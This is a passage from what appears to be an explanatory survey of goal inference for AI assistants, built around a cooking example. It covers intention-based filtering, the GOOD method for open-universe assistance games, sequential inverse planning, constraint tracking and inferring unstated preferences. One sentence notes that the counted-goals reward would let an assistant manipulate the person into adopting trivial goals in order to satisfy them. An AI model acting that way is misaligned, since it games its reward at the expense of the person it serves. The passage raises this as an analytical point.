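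## Which goals should the assistant keep in mind at a given moment?

Maya wants hundreds of things over a week, and no designer could list them all in advance. An assistant can use a much shorter list if it considers only her active goals, the ones she is pursuing now, and draws up the list as she works. It needs some reason to think that the goals it ignores have little effect on what she does next. It also needs to guess, with little computation, which few goals are active.

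### Intentions as a filter

The reason comes from the philosophy of action. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, Michael Bratman (1987) treats intentions as parts of partial plans that organise what a person does over time. Unlike a desire, an intention settles what to do. Maya may want to learn Italian and to eat less butter, but neither desire determines what she does at six o'clock. Once she intends to make soup, she stops comparing soup with everything else she might cook. Her plan is partial because she can intend to make soup before deciding whether to blend it, and she fills in such details when she needs them.

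An intention gives her problems to solve, such as finding a pan and slicing the mushrooms, and rules out options that would clash with it, such as a second dish that needs the same pan. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and resource-bounded practical reasoning*, built this idea into a design for an artificial agent with limited time to think. The agent's existing plans filter its options. It takes the time to weigh the options that fit those plans and drops the rest, unless a separate check finds one important enough to reconsider the plans.

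Bratman and his co-authors were describing how an agent reasons about its own choices, so applying their idea to an assistant extends it. If Maya's plans keep her from considering most options, she won't act on those options either, and an assistant should be able to predict her next half hour from a few intentions. Her plans also need to be consistent, so the assistant can discard any combination of dishes that needs the oven at two temperatures at once. It should also expect some questions to have no answer yet, because Maya may not have thought about, for example, whether to blend the soup.

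The argument doesn't establish how many intentions a person has at once. It is also more useful for predicting what a person will do than for deciding how to help them, because people still care about goals they aren't thinking about. Maya can think only about soup for the hour she spends cooking and still be annoyed when the assistant uses up the bread she needed for tomorrow's lunches.

Blokpoel and colleagues found goal inference tractable when the number of separate goals and the number of options for each were both small. Tracking only the active goals keeps the number of goals down, but it doesn't reduce the options for each one. A person with one dish on the stove could still be making any of 20 dishes.

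### Goals as local targets

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argues in the blog post *On Goal-Models* for thinking of goals as goal-models rather than utility functions. Economists usually describe what a person wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible state of the world. Because it has to cover every state, it generally relies on simple features, such as how much of each good the person consumes. Ngo calls utility functions global but shallow. A goal-model, which he calls local but deep, is a person's representation of how she wants the world to be, of the same kind as her representation of how it is.

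One of Ngo's examples is an architect working on a cathedral. She has a detailed idea of how the parts should fit together and keeps working towards it. She might find it very hard to score how far a different cathedral falls short, or to say what chance of getting one cathedral she would trade for a chance of getting another. Ngo compares this with a rocket fixed on a target, which keeps correcting its course without calculating how bad it would be to miss in each direction. This kind of steering makes most sense close to the goal. A chief executive can steer a company, but a school student who hopes to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer and has to choose between plans by how likely each is to work.

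Maya compared plans when she chose her menu that morning. At the stove, she adjusts the heat or adds flour according to how the soup in the pan differs from the soup she has in mind. An assistant that joins her there needs a good description of the soup she wants, but it doesn't need to rank every way the evening might go. Inverse planning already estimates the effort still needed to reach a goal, which is close to Ngo's idea of distance. A planner with a small search budget estimates this effort best when the goal is near.

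Without a global ranking, the assistant can't always tell which goal should take priority. If there is only enough butter for the soup or the pastry, a utility function would determine which should get it, but two separate goal-models don't, so the assistant would have to ask. Ngo calls the idea inchoate and admits that he doesn't know what a world-model is, so his post offers a way of thinking about goals but no algorithm.

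### A game with a changing set of goals

The assistance games described so far give the person a single θ, which stays fixed and comes from a known set of possibilities. Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, drop both assumptions. They define an *Open-Universe Assistance Game*, borrowing the first part of the name from earlier work on POMDPs in which the agent doesn't know how many objects exist. The state of their game has two parts, the state of the world $s_t$ and a set of goals $G_t$, and the set can gain, lose or change members at every step. If $S_g$ is the set of world states that meet goal g, the reward is the number of active goals that the present state meets:

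$$r(s_t, G_t) = \left|\{\, g \in G_t : s_t \in S_g \,\}\right|$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate the game with a shopper who begins by asking for cake ingredients. After some conversation, the goal becomes a vanilla cake for 12. The shopper then adds "no dairy", and later perhaps a particular brand. As items go into the basket, the assistant removes the goals they satisfy, but it should not remove "no dairy" just because an empty basket contains no dairy.

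In Maya's kitchen, finishing the soup and the garlic bread together earns a reward of 2, and the lunches earn nothing until she adopts them as goals. All goals count equally, so warming a plate earns as much as cooking the dinner. If the assistant can influence what Maya wants, the definition also gives it an odd incentive to talk her into several trivial goals and then meet them, because that would raise the total.

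The game's rules for how the state changes include the probability that Maya will take up the lunches later, so a perfect player would save some bread for them. But exact play is infeasible because the possible goals include anything a person could put into words. Ma and colleagues therefore use an approximation that works from the goals that currently seem likely and doesn't explicitly forecast later ones. They don't claim that it is optimal or that it converges on the right answer.

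### Tracking goals through a conversation

Their method, GOOD (short for "goals from open-ended dialogue"), uses language models for each part of the work. Its hypotheses are sets of goals written in ordinary language. For Maya, one might be "mushroom soup", another "mushroom soup and garlic bread", and a third "lasagne".

After each round, a language model reads the latest exchange alongside the existing sets of goals and proposes new sets, which may include goals the person has only hinted at. The method then removes sets that look unlikely or that the assistant has already achieved, and ranks the rest. Finally, in a separate call, a language model chooses an action, such as searching the shop's stock, adding an item to the basket or asking a question. The prompt contains the conversation, the likely sets and the doubtful ones, which are labelled as doubtful so that the assistant can ask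 about them.

In the simpler version of ranking, a language model picks the most likely set. In the other, it compares two sets at a time and picks the one that fits the conversation better. The preferred set gets two win points and the other gets two loss points. If the two seem equally likely, each gets one win point, or one loss point if they seem equally unlikely. To save time, the model compares only 30 per cent of the possible pairs.

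It turns these points into a Beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a success rate. The distribution has two parameters, α and β (a different β from the one in the Boltzmann formula). In the pseudocode, α is one more than the win points and β is one more than the loss points. The estimated success rate and its variance are

$$\text{mean} = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)}.$$

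The assistant treats a set as certain enough to act on if its mean is at least 0.85 and its variance is at most 0.02. If "mushroom soup" wins its first two comparisons, α is 5 and β is 1, so the mean is 0.83, just short of the threshold. A third win raises it to 0.875, and the assistant can start fetching mushrooms. A set that has lost once needs eight wins rather than three to reach 0.85. The variance test has no effect at these settings, because every set that passes the first test has a variance below 0.017.

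The mean measures how often soup beats its rivals, not the probability that Maya wants soup, so several sets can score above 0.85 at once. The calculation also treats every comparison as an independent trial, although all of them come from one language model reading one conversation. More comparisons will therefore narrow the distribution even when Maya has told the assistant nothing new.

### What the tests of GOOD found

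A language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the people in these experiments by answering the assistant's questions from written profiles. Ma and colleagues wrote ten profiles each for a grocery assistant, a household robot in a simulated home and a programming assistant, and added five bug-fixing tasks from an existing benchmark. One grocery shopper is a busy marketing manager who is allergic to nuts and loves lemon drizzle cake, and another picks food by tarot reading. Two of the robot's users want breakfast, and two want their desks arranged, one neatly and the other with everything spread out within reach. Language models scored the results against the profiles.

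Ma and colleagues mainly compared GOOD with an assistant that read the full conversation and chose its actions directly, without a list of goals. A second baseline worked from a summary of the conversation. All of them ran on small OpenAI models, up to GPT-5.4-mini. In each domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat the baselines on the finished task, at a modestly higher cost per round. The gaps were larger in the robot and programming tasks than in the grocery tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute this to how much error each domain tolerates. Many baskets will suit a person who wants a cake, but only a few sequences of actions put the right objects in the right places. GOOD also took longer to run because it makes extra model calls for every decision.

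The result on finished tasks is weaker evidence than it seems, because GOOD had seven configurations and each baseline had one, and the best of seven will often look good by luck. GOOD also tended to hold longer conversations, so some of its advantage may come from asking more questions rather than keeping track of the answers. It scored far higher on interpretability, but the scoring rules penalised any system that displayed no goals, and the paper acknowledges that this gap is by design.

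Ma and colleagues checked the automatic scores against those of a small group of human raters. For the baskets and action lists, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99 on part of the grocery tasks and 0.85 on part of the robot tasks, so the automatic judging seems reasonable. A more serious limitation is that each profile stays the same throughout the conversation. The simulated shopper reveals her preferences gradually but rarely changes her mind, even though changing goals distinguish this game from older ones.

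Careful ranking of goals is very useful, but only if the true goal is among the candidates. One smaller experiment tested ranking separately from generating candidates, using 30 multiple-choice questions that were not about goals but had known answers. Each question had five answers. When the candidates were four rewordings of each answer, 20 in all, pairwise ranking put a correct one first every time. Asking a model directly for the most likely candidate succeeded 59 to 63 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When a language model instead had to generate ten candidates from the question alone, the right answer was not guaranteed to be among them, and pairwise ranking succeeded only 33 per cent of the time. Every other method did about as well, including having a model simply answer the question (37 per cent).

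### Proposing goals from what the person does

If Maya says very little while she cooks, the assistant has to infer candidate goals from her actions. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) extended Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the particle filter for a fixed list of goals, to cases where no list is given. They tested the extended method on Block Words, a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word from top to bottom and an observer tries to guess the word before it is complete.

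Suppose the player puts *i* on top of a tower that reads *nk*. "Pink" comes to mind at once, because *ink* is most of the word. Next the player puts *t* on top of the loose *p*. The letters *ink* still suggest "pink", but someone spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the *p*, since they would have to take the *t* off again. If the mistake added two moves, a player spelling "pink" would be about seven times less likely to make it than to make the direct move, with the Boltzmann parameter at 1, the value that best fitted people's guesses.

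The algorithm combines the quick association with the slower check. At each step it does the following:

1. It proposes N new goals from a cheap cue. In Block Words the cue is a model of which letters tend to follow which, and it completes the partial word the player has just been working on.
2. It works out how someone pursuing each new goal would have acted from the beginning, and weights the goal by how well that accounts for everything the player has done.
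3. It updates the weights of the older goals and draws N hypotheses from the whole collection, much as the original filter does, then merges any duplicates.

The second step contains a correction. Some goals come to mind more easily than others, and an assistant shouldn't believe in a goal just because the cue keeps suggesting it. The algorithm therefore divides each new goal's weight by the probability of proposing it:

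$$w(g) = \frac{P(g,\ \text{plans, states and actions so far})}{Q(g \mid s_t, a_t)}$$

Suppose the assistant sees butter and flour in a pan and proposes lasagne with probability 0.6 and mushroom soup with probability 0.2. Each dish has a prior probability of 0.05, and Maya's actions have a probability of 0.3 under either one. Each lasagne proposal gets a weight of 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.6, or 0.025, and each soup proposal gets 0.05 × 0.3 / 0.2, or 0.075. Lasagne is proposed three times as often but gets a third of the weight each time, so over many proposals the two dishes get about the same total weight, as they should given their equal priors and likelihoods.

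Now suppose the assistant keeps three hypotheses instead of all 20 dishes. Butter and flour suggest a sauce, so it draws mushroom soup, lasagne and cauliflower cheese, which it considers equally likely. It does no planning for the other 17. Then Maya pours stock into the pan. If that step has a probability of 0.6 for someone making soup and 0.05 for someone making either of the others, the probability of soup rises from one third to about 0.86. The assistant may also add chicken pie as a new hypothesis because of the stock, but it has to check the pie against everything Maya has done so far, including slicing mushrooms at the start. If the pie has no mushrooms, it gets a low weight and will probably be dropped when the assistant next draws three hypotheses.

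### How closely the method resembles people

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the guesses of 100 people recruited online, who each watched 8 of 16 scenarios. The observers knew only that the word had three to eight letters. Depending on the scenario, the blocks could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The video paused at set points so the observers could add guesses or withdraw earlier ones. A correct guess earned ten cents divided by the number of guesses the observer had at the time, which discouraged long lists.

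Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the new algorithm with two alternatives: exact inference, which weighed every possible word from the start, and the cue alone, which proposed words without checking whether the player's moves made sense. To score similarity, they divided the probability that a model's guesses shared with people's by the total that either covered. Identical guesses score 1, and two distributions that agree on half their probability score one third. The new algorithm scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference 0.31, and the cue alone between 0.30 and 0.32. Two randomly chosen halves of the human group scored 0.44 against each other.

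The overall margins are small, but the differences are clearer in scenarios like the "pink" example, where the cue suggests words that would be irrational goals given the player's moves. In these scenarios, people and the algorithm were considerably more accurate than the cue alone. In one, the player stacked *m* on *f*. Observers recognized that this made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take", and the cue alone was the only model that didn't reflect this. People seem to check their first associations against the assumption that the player is acting sensibly.

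The algorithm matched people best with just two hypotheses. It scored 0.354, against 0.341 with fifty, and it also best reproduced how much people's answers varied. The gap is too narrow to show that people hold exactly two possibilities in mind, but it fits Bratman's view that people save effort by considering little at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues may have helped the algorithm by excluding 139 of the 800 responses. The observers who gave those responses had only added guesses and never withdrawn any, contrary to the instructions, so they behaved least like a method that discards hypotheses.

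Keeping so few hypotheses also reproduces people's mistakes. Some scenarios were garden paths, in which the first moves suggest a plausible word but turn out to be preparation for another. In one, observers and the algorithm both still favored "atom" and "custom" after exact inference had shifted away from them. People recovered more slowly than the algorithm did when it had more hypotheses, perhaps because it proposes new goals at every step and people do so only when their current ideas fail. In another scenario, the word was "chump", but the early moves suggested "jump" and "hump". Most observers thought of "chump" only at the twelfth and last step. Exact inference had given it a substantial probability by the tenth, because it considers every possible word from the start.

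### What an assistant should copy

An assistant doesn't need to make the same mistakes, and the running times show how much computing time it would take to avoid them. The table gives results on a laptop with the faster of two search methods. Accuracy is the average probability assigned to the true word, and the last column is its standard deviation across runs.

| Method | Seconds per action | Average accuracy | Variation between runs |
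|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference over all words | 7.31 | 0.153 | 0 |
| Open-ended search, 2 hypotheses | 0.08 | 0.177 | 0.218 |
| Open-ended search, 20 hypotheses | 0.44 | 0.173 | 0.069 |
| Cue alone, 2 hypotheses | 0.0004 | 0.145 | 0.171 |

With two hypotheses, the open-ended search was about 90 times as fast as exact inference and slightly more accurate on average. Exact inference can be less accurate because it is exact only relative to its assumptions about which words players choose, and those assumptions were rough. Accuracy was low throughout because the early moves are consistent with hundreds of words. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan presents this speed as removing a main obstacle to assistants that track their own uncertainty.

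The last column matters more for an assistant than for a theory of human thinking, because the averages come from many runs and Maya's assistant gets only one evening. With two hypotheses, a single run may be confidently right or may miss the true word altogether. Using twenty cuts the variation by two thirds and still takes less than half a second per action.

Considering more hypotheses also protects against the "chump" problem. Suppose Maya is making a soufflé, which the cue suggests only 2 per cent of the time. An assistant that proposes two dishes per step has a 67 per cent chance of getting through ten steps without considering a soufflé. If it proposes twenty per step, the chance drops below 2 per cent. No number of proposals will help if the cue never suggests a soufflé, so an assistant should occasionally propose a dish at random.

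### Learning which steps belong together

In Block Words the cue is easy to build, because dictionaries and text collections show which letters go together. A household assistant would need similar knowledge of which steps go together in cooking, cleaning and packing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting this knowledge from language models, much as GOOD uses one to guess unstated goals. An earlier approach learned it by watching the person.

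In *Modeling Human Understanding of Complex Intentional Action*, Nakahashi, Baker and Tenenbaum (2016) studied workers who crossed a simulated warehouse and collected items on the way to a destination. Each job had one or more item lists, and the worker followed one of them on each trip. The observer saw only the paths and had to work out how many lists there were and what was on them. Workers also took extra items that lay on their route, which made this harder.

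The model assumes that workers move approximately rationally from one subgoal to the next, so a detour to an item is strong evidence that the item was on the worker's list. It uses a Dirichlet process for the number of lists, a probability distribution that puts no upper limit on the number of groups but favours few. The prior probability that a path came from an existing list is proportional to the number of other paths assigned to that list, and the prior probability that it came from a new list is proportional to a constant, 0.015. With eight paths, a new list has a prior probability of about 0.2 per cent, so the model adds one only when the existing lists explain a path very badly.

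Twenty-nine people did the same task for 22 jobs, and their answers correlated at 0.973 with the model's. The correlation was only 0.644 for a version that analysed each path separately, because it kept inferring new lists when one list would have explained the paths. In one job, every path included item 5 along with various other items, and several paths took a detour to reach it. Both the people and the full model inferred that the list contained only item 5.

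Nakahashi and colleagues then simulated a helper that learned the lists from a worker's past trips and fetched one of the items itself. After a few observed trips, it did almost as well as a helper that knew the true lists. The alternatives needed more data and helped less consistently. The worker was also a computer program, and it always replanned correctly once the helper announced what it would fetch. Nakahashi and colleagues call their scenarios extremely simplistic compared with real behaviour. There were also only 63 possible lists, few enough to check one by one, because a list held at most one item from each of three rows of three. The model does not fix the number of lists in use, but it still starts with every possible list.

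Maya's assistant could use her past dinners in place of past trips. If she has often followed butter and flour with mushrooms and stock, the assistant can propose soup as soon as she adds the flour. Its proposals would be less sensible when she tries something new.

### How much the shorter list saves

The assistant reduces its work most by combining only the goals that Maya is pursuing at the same time. While she is working only on the main course, it considers 20 dishes instead of 8,000 three-course menus, and cues from the pan narrow the 20 to three. If she also starts some bread, and three kinds are likely, it considers nine combinations.

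Narrowing the list of dishes doesn't narrow the beliefs Maya might hold. With the coarse beliefs used earlier and a kitchen the assistant can see completely, going from 20 dishes to three reduces the hypotheses from about 2.3 × 10¹¹ to 3.4 × 10¹⁰, and checking them all would still take about eleven months per action. Also, nothing Maya has done at the stove points to her guest's nut allergy, so a cue based on her cooking would not lead the assistant to consider it.

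## What happens to the goals the assistant leaves out?

An assistant that tracks only Maya's active goals could make serious mistakes while helping her cook soup. It might forget a standing constraint and put walnuts in the guest's bowl. It might use the last of the bread for croutons and leave none for the lunches she hasn't started making. It might also miss a step that Maya didn't mention because she thought it was obvious, or a goal that it never considered. These omissions have different causes, and researchers have proposed different remedies.

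### Deciding what to drop

An assistant that can keep only a limited set of hypotheses has to drop some, usually the ones that seem least likely. GOOD removes its least likely sets of goals, and a particle filter tends to lose hypotheses with little weight. Probability is a sensible guide to what Maya will do next, but it doesn't measure how much harm a mistake would do.

A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates the difference. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a guest is allergic to nuts and a 30 per cent chance that Maya wants parsley on the soup. Ignoring a real allergy would cost 100 units, and forgetting the parsley would cost 1. If the assistant ranks the two by probability alone, it drops the allergy first. If it multiplies each probability by the loss, the allergy has an expected loss of 0.02 × 100 = 2 and the parsley 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, so it drops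 the parsley. In general, it would keep a goal g whenever

$$P(g)\,L(g) > c,$$

where L(g) is how much worse things turn out if the goal is real and the assistant ignores it, and c is the cost of keeping track of it.

The rule depends on estimates of loss that the assistant may have no good way to make. A one-in-a-million chance of losing ten million units has an expected loss of 10, so a few wild guesses about unlikely disasters could displace everything else from the model. The loss also depends on what the assistant is about to do. Ignoring the allergy does no harm while the assistant slices mushrooms, but could do serious harm when it reaches for the walnuts. The assistant could therefore leave the allergy out of its model for most of the evening, as long as something prompts it to consider the allergy again before it matters.

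### Keeping a separate list of constraints

An assistant can leave standing constraints, such as a guest's allergy, out of its hypotheses about a person's goal and check every action against them separately. Building ten yes-or-no constraints into the hypotheses would give it 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as many to consider, while a separate list needs only ten checks per action. The drawback is that constraints also affect what Maya does. If she leaves the walnuts out of a recipe because of her guest's allergy, an assistant that ignores the allergy when inferring her goal will wrongly conclude that she is making something else.

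Language models have often failed to apply a constraint that the user stated earlier in the conversation. *CURATe* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 337 cases in each of several scenarios. A user first mentioned a severe allergy, phobia, physical limitation or trauma, then asked some trivia questions, and finally asked whether to do something that the constraint made dangerous. The models took the constraint into account 75.1 per cent of the time on average. When the user added that three other people were keen on the activity, the average fell to 43.2 per cent. It fell much less when the three people had unrelated wishes, so most of the drop came from the conflict between the other people's wishes and the user's safety.

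In a scenario with two other people, six models passed 47.8 per cent of the time. Reminding them to consider the user's personal risks and constraints raised this to 94.6 per cent, while asking them to be helpful and harmless raised it only to 51.5 per cent. The models evidently had the information but needed a prompt to use it, which a checklist would provide before every action. The size of the contrast matters more than the exact percentages, because these models are now old and the one that graded the answers, Llama 3.1 405B, also got the highest score. Maya's case is more complicated because the allergy is her guest's. When Alberts and colleagues gave the constraint to a companion instead of the user, Llama 3.1 405B's pass rate fell from 84.9 to 64.9 per cent, though one other model barely changed and another improved.

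The assistant also has to remember the constraint until it matters. A language model keeps a record of the conversation, called a key-value cache, which grows with every exchange. On a phone or household device, the cache can soon become too large, so the system has to discard parts of it. In *Will My Assistant Remember My Allergy?*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 conversations of 30 rounds in which a user mentioned facts such as a drug allergy in passing and needed them at the end. A small model recalled 97 per cent of these facts with its full cache, but at most 1 per cent when it kept only a fifth of the cache, under any of the discarding methods tested.

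Earlier tests produced much better results because they gave the method the final question before it selected what to keep. In the same conversations, this raised recall to as much as 87 per cent. An assistant doesn't have the question in advance, and a passing remark about an allergy doesn't stand out among requests for reminders and shopping lists. The best method had to keep 60 per cent of the memory to recall 80 per cent of the facts.

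Zhu and colleagues then had the same model write lasting facts into a separate store and added them back when the question came. This recovered the allergy 51 per cent of the time. The remaining failures came from facts the model hadn't recognised as worth storing, so a separate store helps only if the assistant knows what to put in it. When models with compressed memory forgot something, they nearly always asked the user to repeat it rather than inventing an answer. But those questions called directly for the missing fact. Stirring soup doesn't call directly for the allergy, so the assistant may not think to ask about it.

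Even a perfect list doesn't tell the assistant which actions would break a constraint. *DailySafe* (2026), a set of tests for conversational assistants, includes cases where a cutting board is safe to reuse only if the user has cleaned it since it touched something harmful. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether assistants notice timing problems without being prompted. In one example, a user who is having a tooth out at 11:30 asks at 10:05 whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. An assistant that only answers the question will miss the possibility that the user shouldn't drink anything. Maya's assistant likewise has to remember which board touched the walnuts, even though that has nothing to do with making soup.

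### Protecting goals the assistant can't see

An assistant can protect later goals without knowing what they are if it avoids closing off options. Krakovna and colleagues proposed one version of this, relative reachability, in 2018. The assistant compares the states it could still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing, and penalizes any reduction. Making croutons from the last of the bread would be penalized because croutons can't be turned back into a loaf. Slicing the mushrooms would also be penalized, even though Maya wants them sliced.

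Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked for evidence of which changes the person would mind. A home already reflects what its occupants want, because they have been acting in it. Suppose a glass jug stands between the stove and the fridge. If a cook who didn't care about the jug had a one-in-five chance of knocking it over on each trip, it would survive ten trips about 11 per cent of the time. If a cook who did care would never knock it over, finding it intact after ten trips multiplies the odds that Maya cares about it by about nine.

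Their algorithm, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to whole histories. For each possible set of wishes θ, it adds up the probabilities of all the ways a Boltzmann-rational person could have arrived at the present state $s_0$:

$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{possible pasts}} p(\text{past},\, s_0 \mid \theta).$$

The algorithm then searches for the wishes θ that make the present state most likely, and combines them with the instruction the robot has received. Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with relative reachability in small grid worlds.

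| What the robot should do | Relative reachability | Inferring wishes from the present state |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase near the person's route | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid breaking a moving toy train | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Pick apples without being told to | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use a battery to keep the train running without being told to | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from the person's route | Succeeds | Fails |

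The algorithm failed to protect the distant vase because the person had never gone near it. The vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it, so the algorithm could infer nothing from finding it intact, just as the assistant could learn nothing about Maya from a jug in a corner. When the algorithm didn't assume a particular starting point for the person, some of her possible histories passed the vase, and the algorithm learned to avoid the vase.

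The method is better at inferring what to avoid than what to do. When it overestimated how long the person had been acting, it still learned not to break things, but it underestimated her interest in apples because she had picked only two in all that time. Shah and colleagues suggest separating the person's task from "frame conditions" that hold across tasks, such as not breaking vases. An assistant could add these to its list of standing constraints. The researchers tested the method only in tiny worlds, gave the robot the rules, and chose the relevant features by hand. The method would also struggle with the guest's allergy, because Maya eats nuts herself and may have an open bag of walnuts on the counter, which would suggest that nuts are welcome.

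### Steps too obvious to mention

Suppose Maya asks the assistant to make the soup smooth. She thinks the only way is to push it through a sieve, which would also remove the tough bits of mushroom stalk. She wants those bits out but doesn't say so, because she expects the sieve to remove them. The assistant knows there is a blender in the cupboard, which would leave the bits in.

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding such steps. It looks for *bottlenecks*, which are states that every route to the goal passes through. A person has no reason to request something she thinks is unavoidable, so any bottleneck in her model of the task might be something she wants. The assistant doesn't know exactly what she believes is possible, so it considers a range of models she might have. To test a state in one of these models,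 it penalizes passing through that state by more than the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive total reward, some route avoids the state, so it is not a bottleneck.

The assistant then looks for a plan that includes every bottleneck it has found. If one exists, the assistant can follow it without asking anything. Otherwise, it first asks about the bottlenecks it can't reach at all. It would have to settle these questions eventually, and if the person wants any of these bottlenecks, no plan will work and it can stop asking. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking about these first minimises the expected number of questions. For bottlenecks it can reach separately but not together, the assistant chooses its questions by solving another Markov decision process, whose states record what it has learned so far.

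Suppose Maya might expect fresh parsley from a plant that has died, a sieved soup, and ten minutes for the soup to stand. There is time to sieve the soup or let it stand, but not both. The assistant asks about the parsley first. If she wants parsley, the assistant has to tell her that the plan won't work. If she doesn't, it asks about sieving. If she doesn't want the soup sieved either, the assistant can let it stand without asking again. It needs a third question, about letting the soup stand, only if she wants it sieved.

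In mazes with 64 states, this strategy averaged 3.2 questions, while asking about every bottleneck took 11.6. In a layout of four connected rooms, both strategies averaged 3.2. Each configuration had only three runs, and some results for smaller worlds are inconsistent. For one layout, the paper reports averages of 2.0 and 3.7 questions next to a reduction of zero. One step of the computation also took over five minutes, even in a world of 64 states.

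Tulli and colleagues also showed 54 people two robots. One asked a single well-chosen question, and the other asked 5 or 22, depending on the scenario. Thirty-seven people preferred the first robot, but that may show little more than a dislike of long questionnaires. The participants' answers are a bigger problem for the method, which assumes that people can always say correctly whether they want a given step. Their answers matched the best plan only 68 per cent of the time.

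### Noticing that a goal is missing

Even with all these remedies, some goals won't come up in any list, cue or question. The assistant can't infer such a goal, but it may be able to tell that something is missing. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use the Boltzmann parameter β to detect this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The robot estimates β together with the person's goal instead of fixing it in advance. β is high for a goal that explains her behaviour well. If no goal on the list does, she looks erratic whichever one the robot assumes, and β is low for all of them.

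Suppose Maya can stay in the kitchen or go out to the balcony, and going out is 3 units worse than staying for every dish on the list. She goes out. The probability of that move is about 0.05 if β is 1 and about 0.43 if β is 0.1. If the assistant initially considered the two values equally likely, it now gives the lower value a probability of 90 per cent, and a second such move would raise this to 99 per cent. The lower β also makes the assistant more cautious, because each action shifts its goal probabilities less.

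Once β is low, the assistant can ask what Maya is doing, disregard the action, or learn less from it. Bobu and colleagues tested the last of these on a robot arm that people corrected by pushing it. The calculation had to run in real time, so they estimated β from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

Here u is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features the robot models, k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the weight on effort. If the robot models only the cup's height, a straight downward push lowers the cup efficiently, so β is high. Twisting the cup upright may also lower it a little, but very inefficiently, so β is low and the robot barely changes its estimate of how high the person wants the cup.

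Twelve people each used this method and a standard one with a fixed β. With the new method, the robot ended up significantly closer to the desired behaviour when people corrected something it had no concept of, but there was no significant difference when they corrected something it knew about. Participants also reported fewer unwanted changes with the new method, but they didn't rate the robot significantly better at understanding what they wanted. This fits the method, which prevents the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it the right one.

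It also fails when a known goal happens to fit the person's behavior. In one test, people moved the arm to keep a coffee cup away from their own bodies, a goal the robot's model did not include. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, so the robot confidently inferred that they wanted to protect the laptop. Bobu and colleagues warn that this error becomes more likely as the set of hypotheses grows richer, because at least one hypothesis will fit almost any single action. An assistant that uses a language model to propose goals would be especially prone to this error, and might need to watch Maya for some time before none of the proposed goals fit her behavior. A low β may mean that Maya has an unlisted goal, but it may also mean that she is tired or has moved on to another task.

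### Serving preferences or filling a role

The remedies so far rest on the assumption that an ideal assistant would serve everything Maya cares about, so that every omission is a loss. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that ideal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They object that trying to satisfy a person's preferences as fully as possible treats those preferences as fixed, complete and independent of context, when people often form them as they go, from values they may never have weighed against one another. If Maya's preferences change during the evening, it is also unclear which ones the assistant should satisfy.

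Tan and colleagues would instead hold an AI system to standards that suit its role. A system with a narrow job should meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. The people affected should negotiate and agree on those standards. A good kitchen assistant doesn't serve nuts to someone allergic to them, so it wouldn't need to infer how much Maya cares about her guest's health. Some of its constraints would come from its role, and they would protect the guest even if Maya were careless.

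Tan and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of the preference-based approach recognise that preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour. A supporter could reply that these are reasons to model preferences better. The open-universe game of Ma and colleagues is one attempt to do so, though they don't present it as a reply to this criticism. Like Tan and colleagues, they hold that people construct their preferences over time. A supporter could also argue that roles are too vague to replace preferences. The standards for helping with dinner may not cover tomorrow's lunches, and if a good assistant is one that finds out about the lunches, it again has to work out what Maya wants.

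Both approaches would exclude the walnuts, one by assigning a large loss and the other by a rule. They differ more over trade-offs. The pruning rule belongs with the preference-based approach because it requires measuring every loss on a single scale, and Tan and colleagues doubt that people's values always fit on one. Weighing everything together also has risks. Alberts and colleagues interpret their results as a bias towards satisfying several people's desires at the expense of one person's safety, which a firm rule would prevent. But a rule about allergies can't settle whether the last of the bread should become croutons, because that depends on how much the lunches matter to Maya. She may not have thought about that yet.

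## How can the assistant model only the part of the world the task involves?

Even after cutting Maya's 20 possible dishes to three, the assistant has far too much work, because most of its hypotheses come from what she might believe about 12 facts about the kitchen. Only a few of those facts are relevant to soup. The assistant could ignore the others by using a *task-specific submodel*, a small model containing only the objects, facts and mental states that matter to the task.

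The assistant has to choose what to include in the submodel before using it to reason. Whether the dishwasher is running seems irrelevant to soup, but it matters if the soup bowls are inside. To prove that a fact makes no difference, the assistant would have to compare its conclusions with and without that fact, which means running the larger model it is trying to avoid. This is the problem of relevance that Zeppi and Blokpoel raised about short lists of goals, and philosophers discuss it as part of the frame problem. In practice, either a designer chooses in advance what to include or the system makes a guess that takes little computation.

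### Dividing the task by hand

In *CAPIR*, Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues (2011) let a designer choose which part of the world to model. They built computer-controlled helpers for games, including one in which a dog helps the player hunt ghosts in a maze. Ghosts run away from anyone within four steps, and the player can only shoot from three steps away, so the dog has to help corner them.

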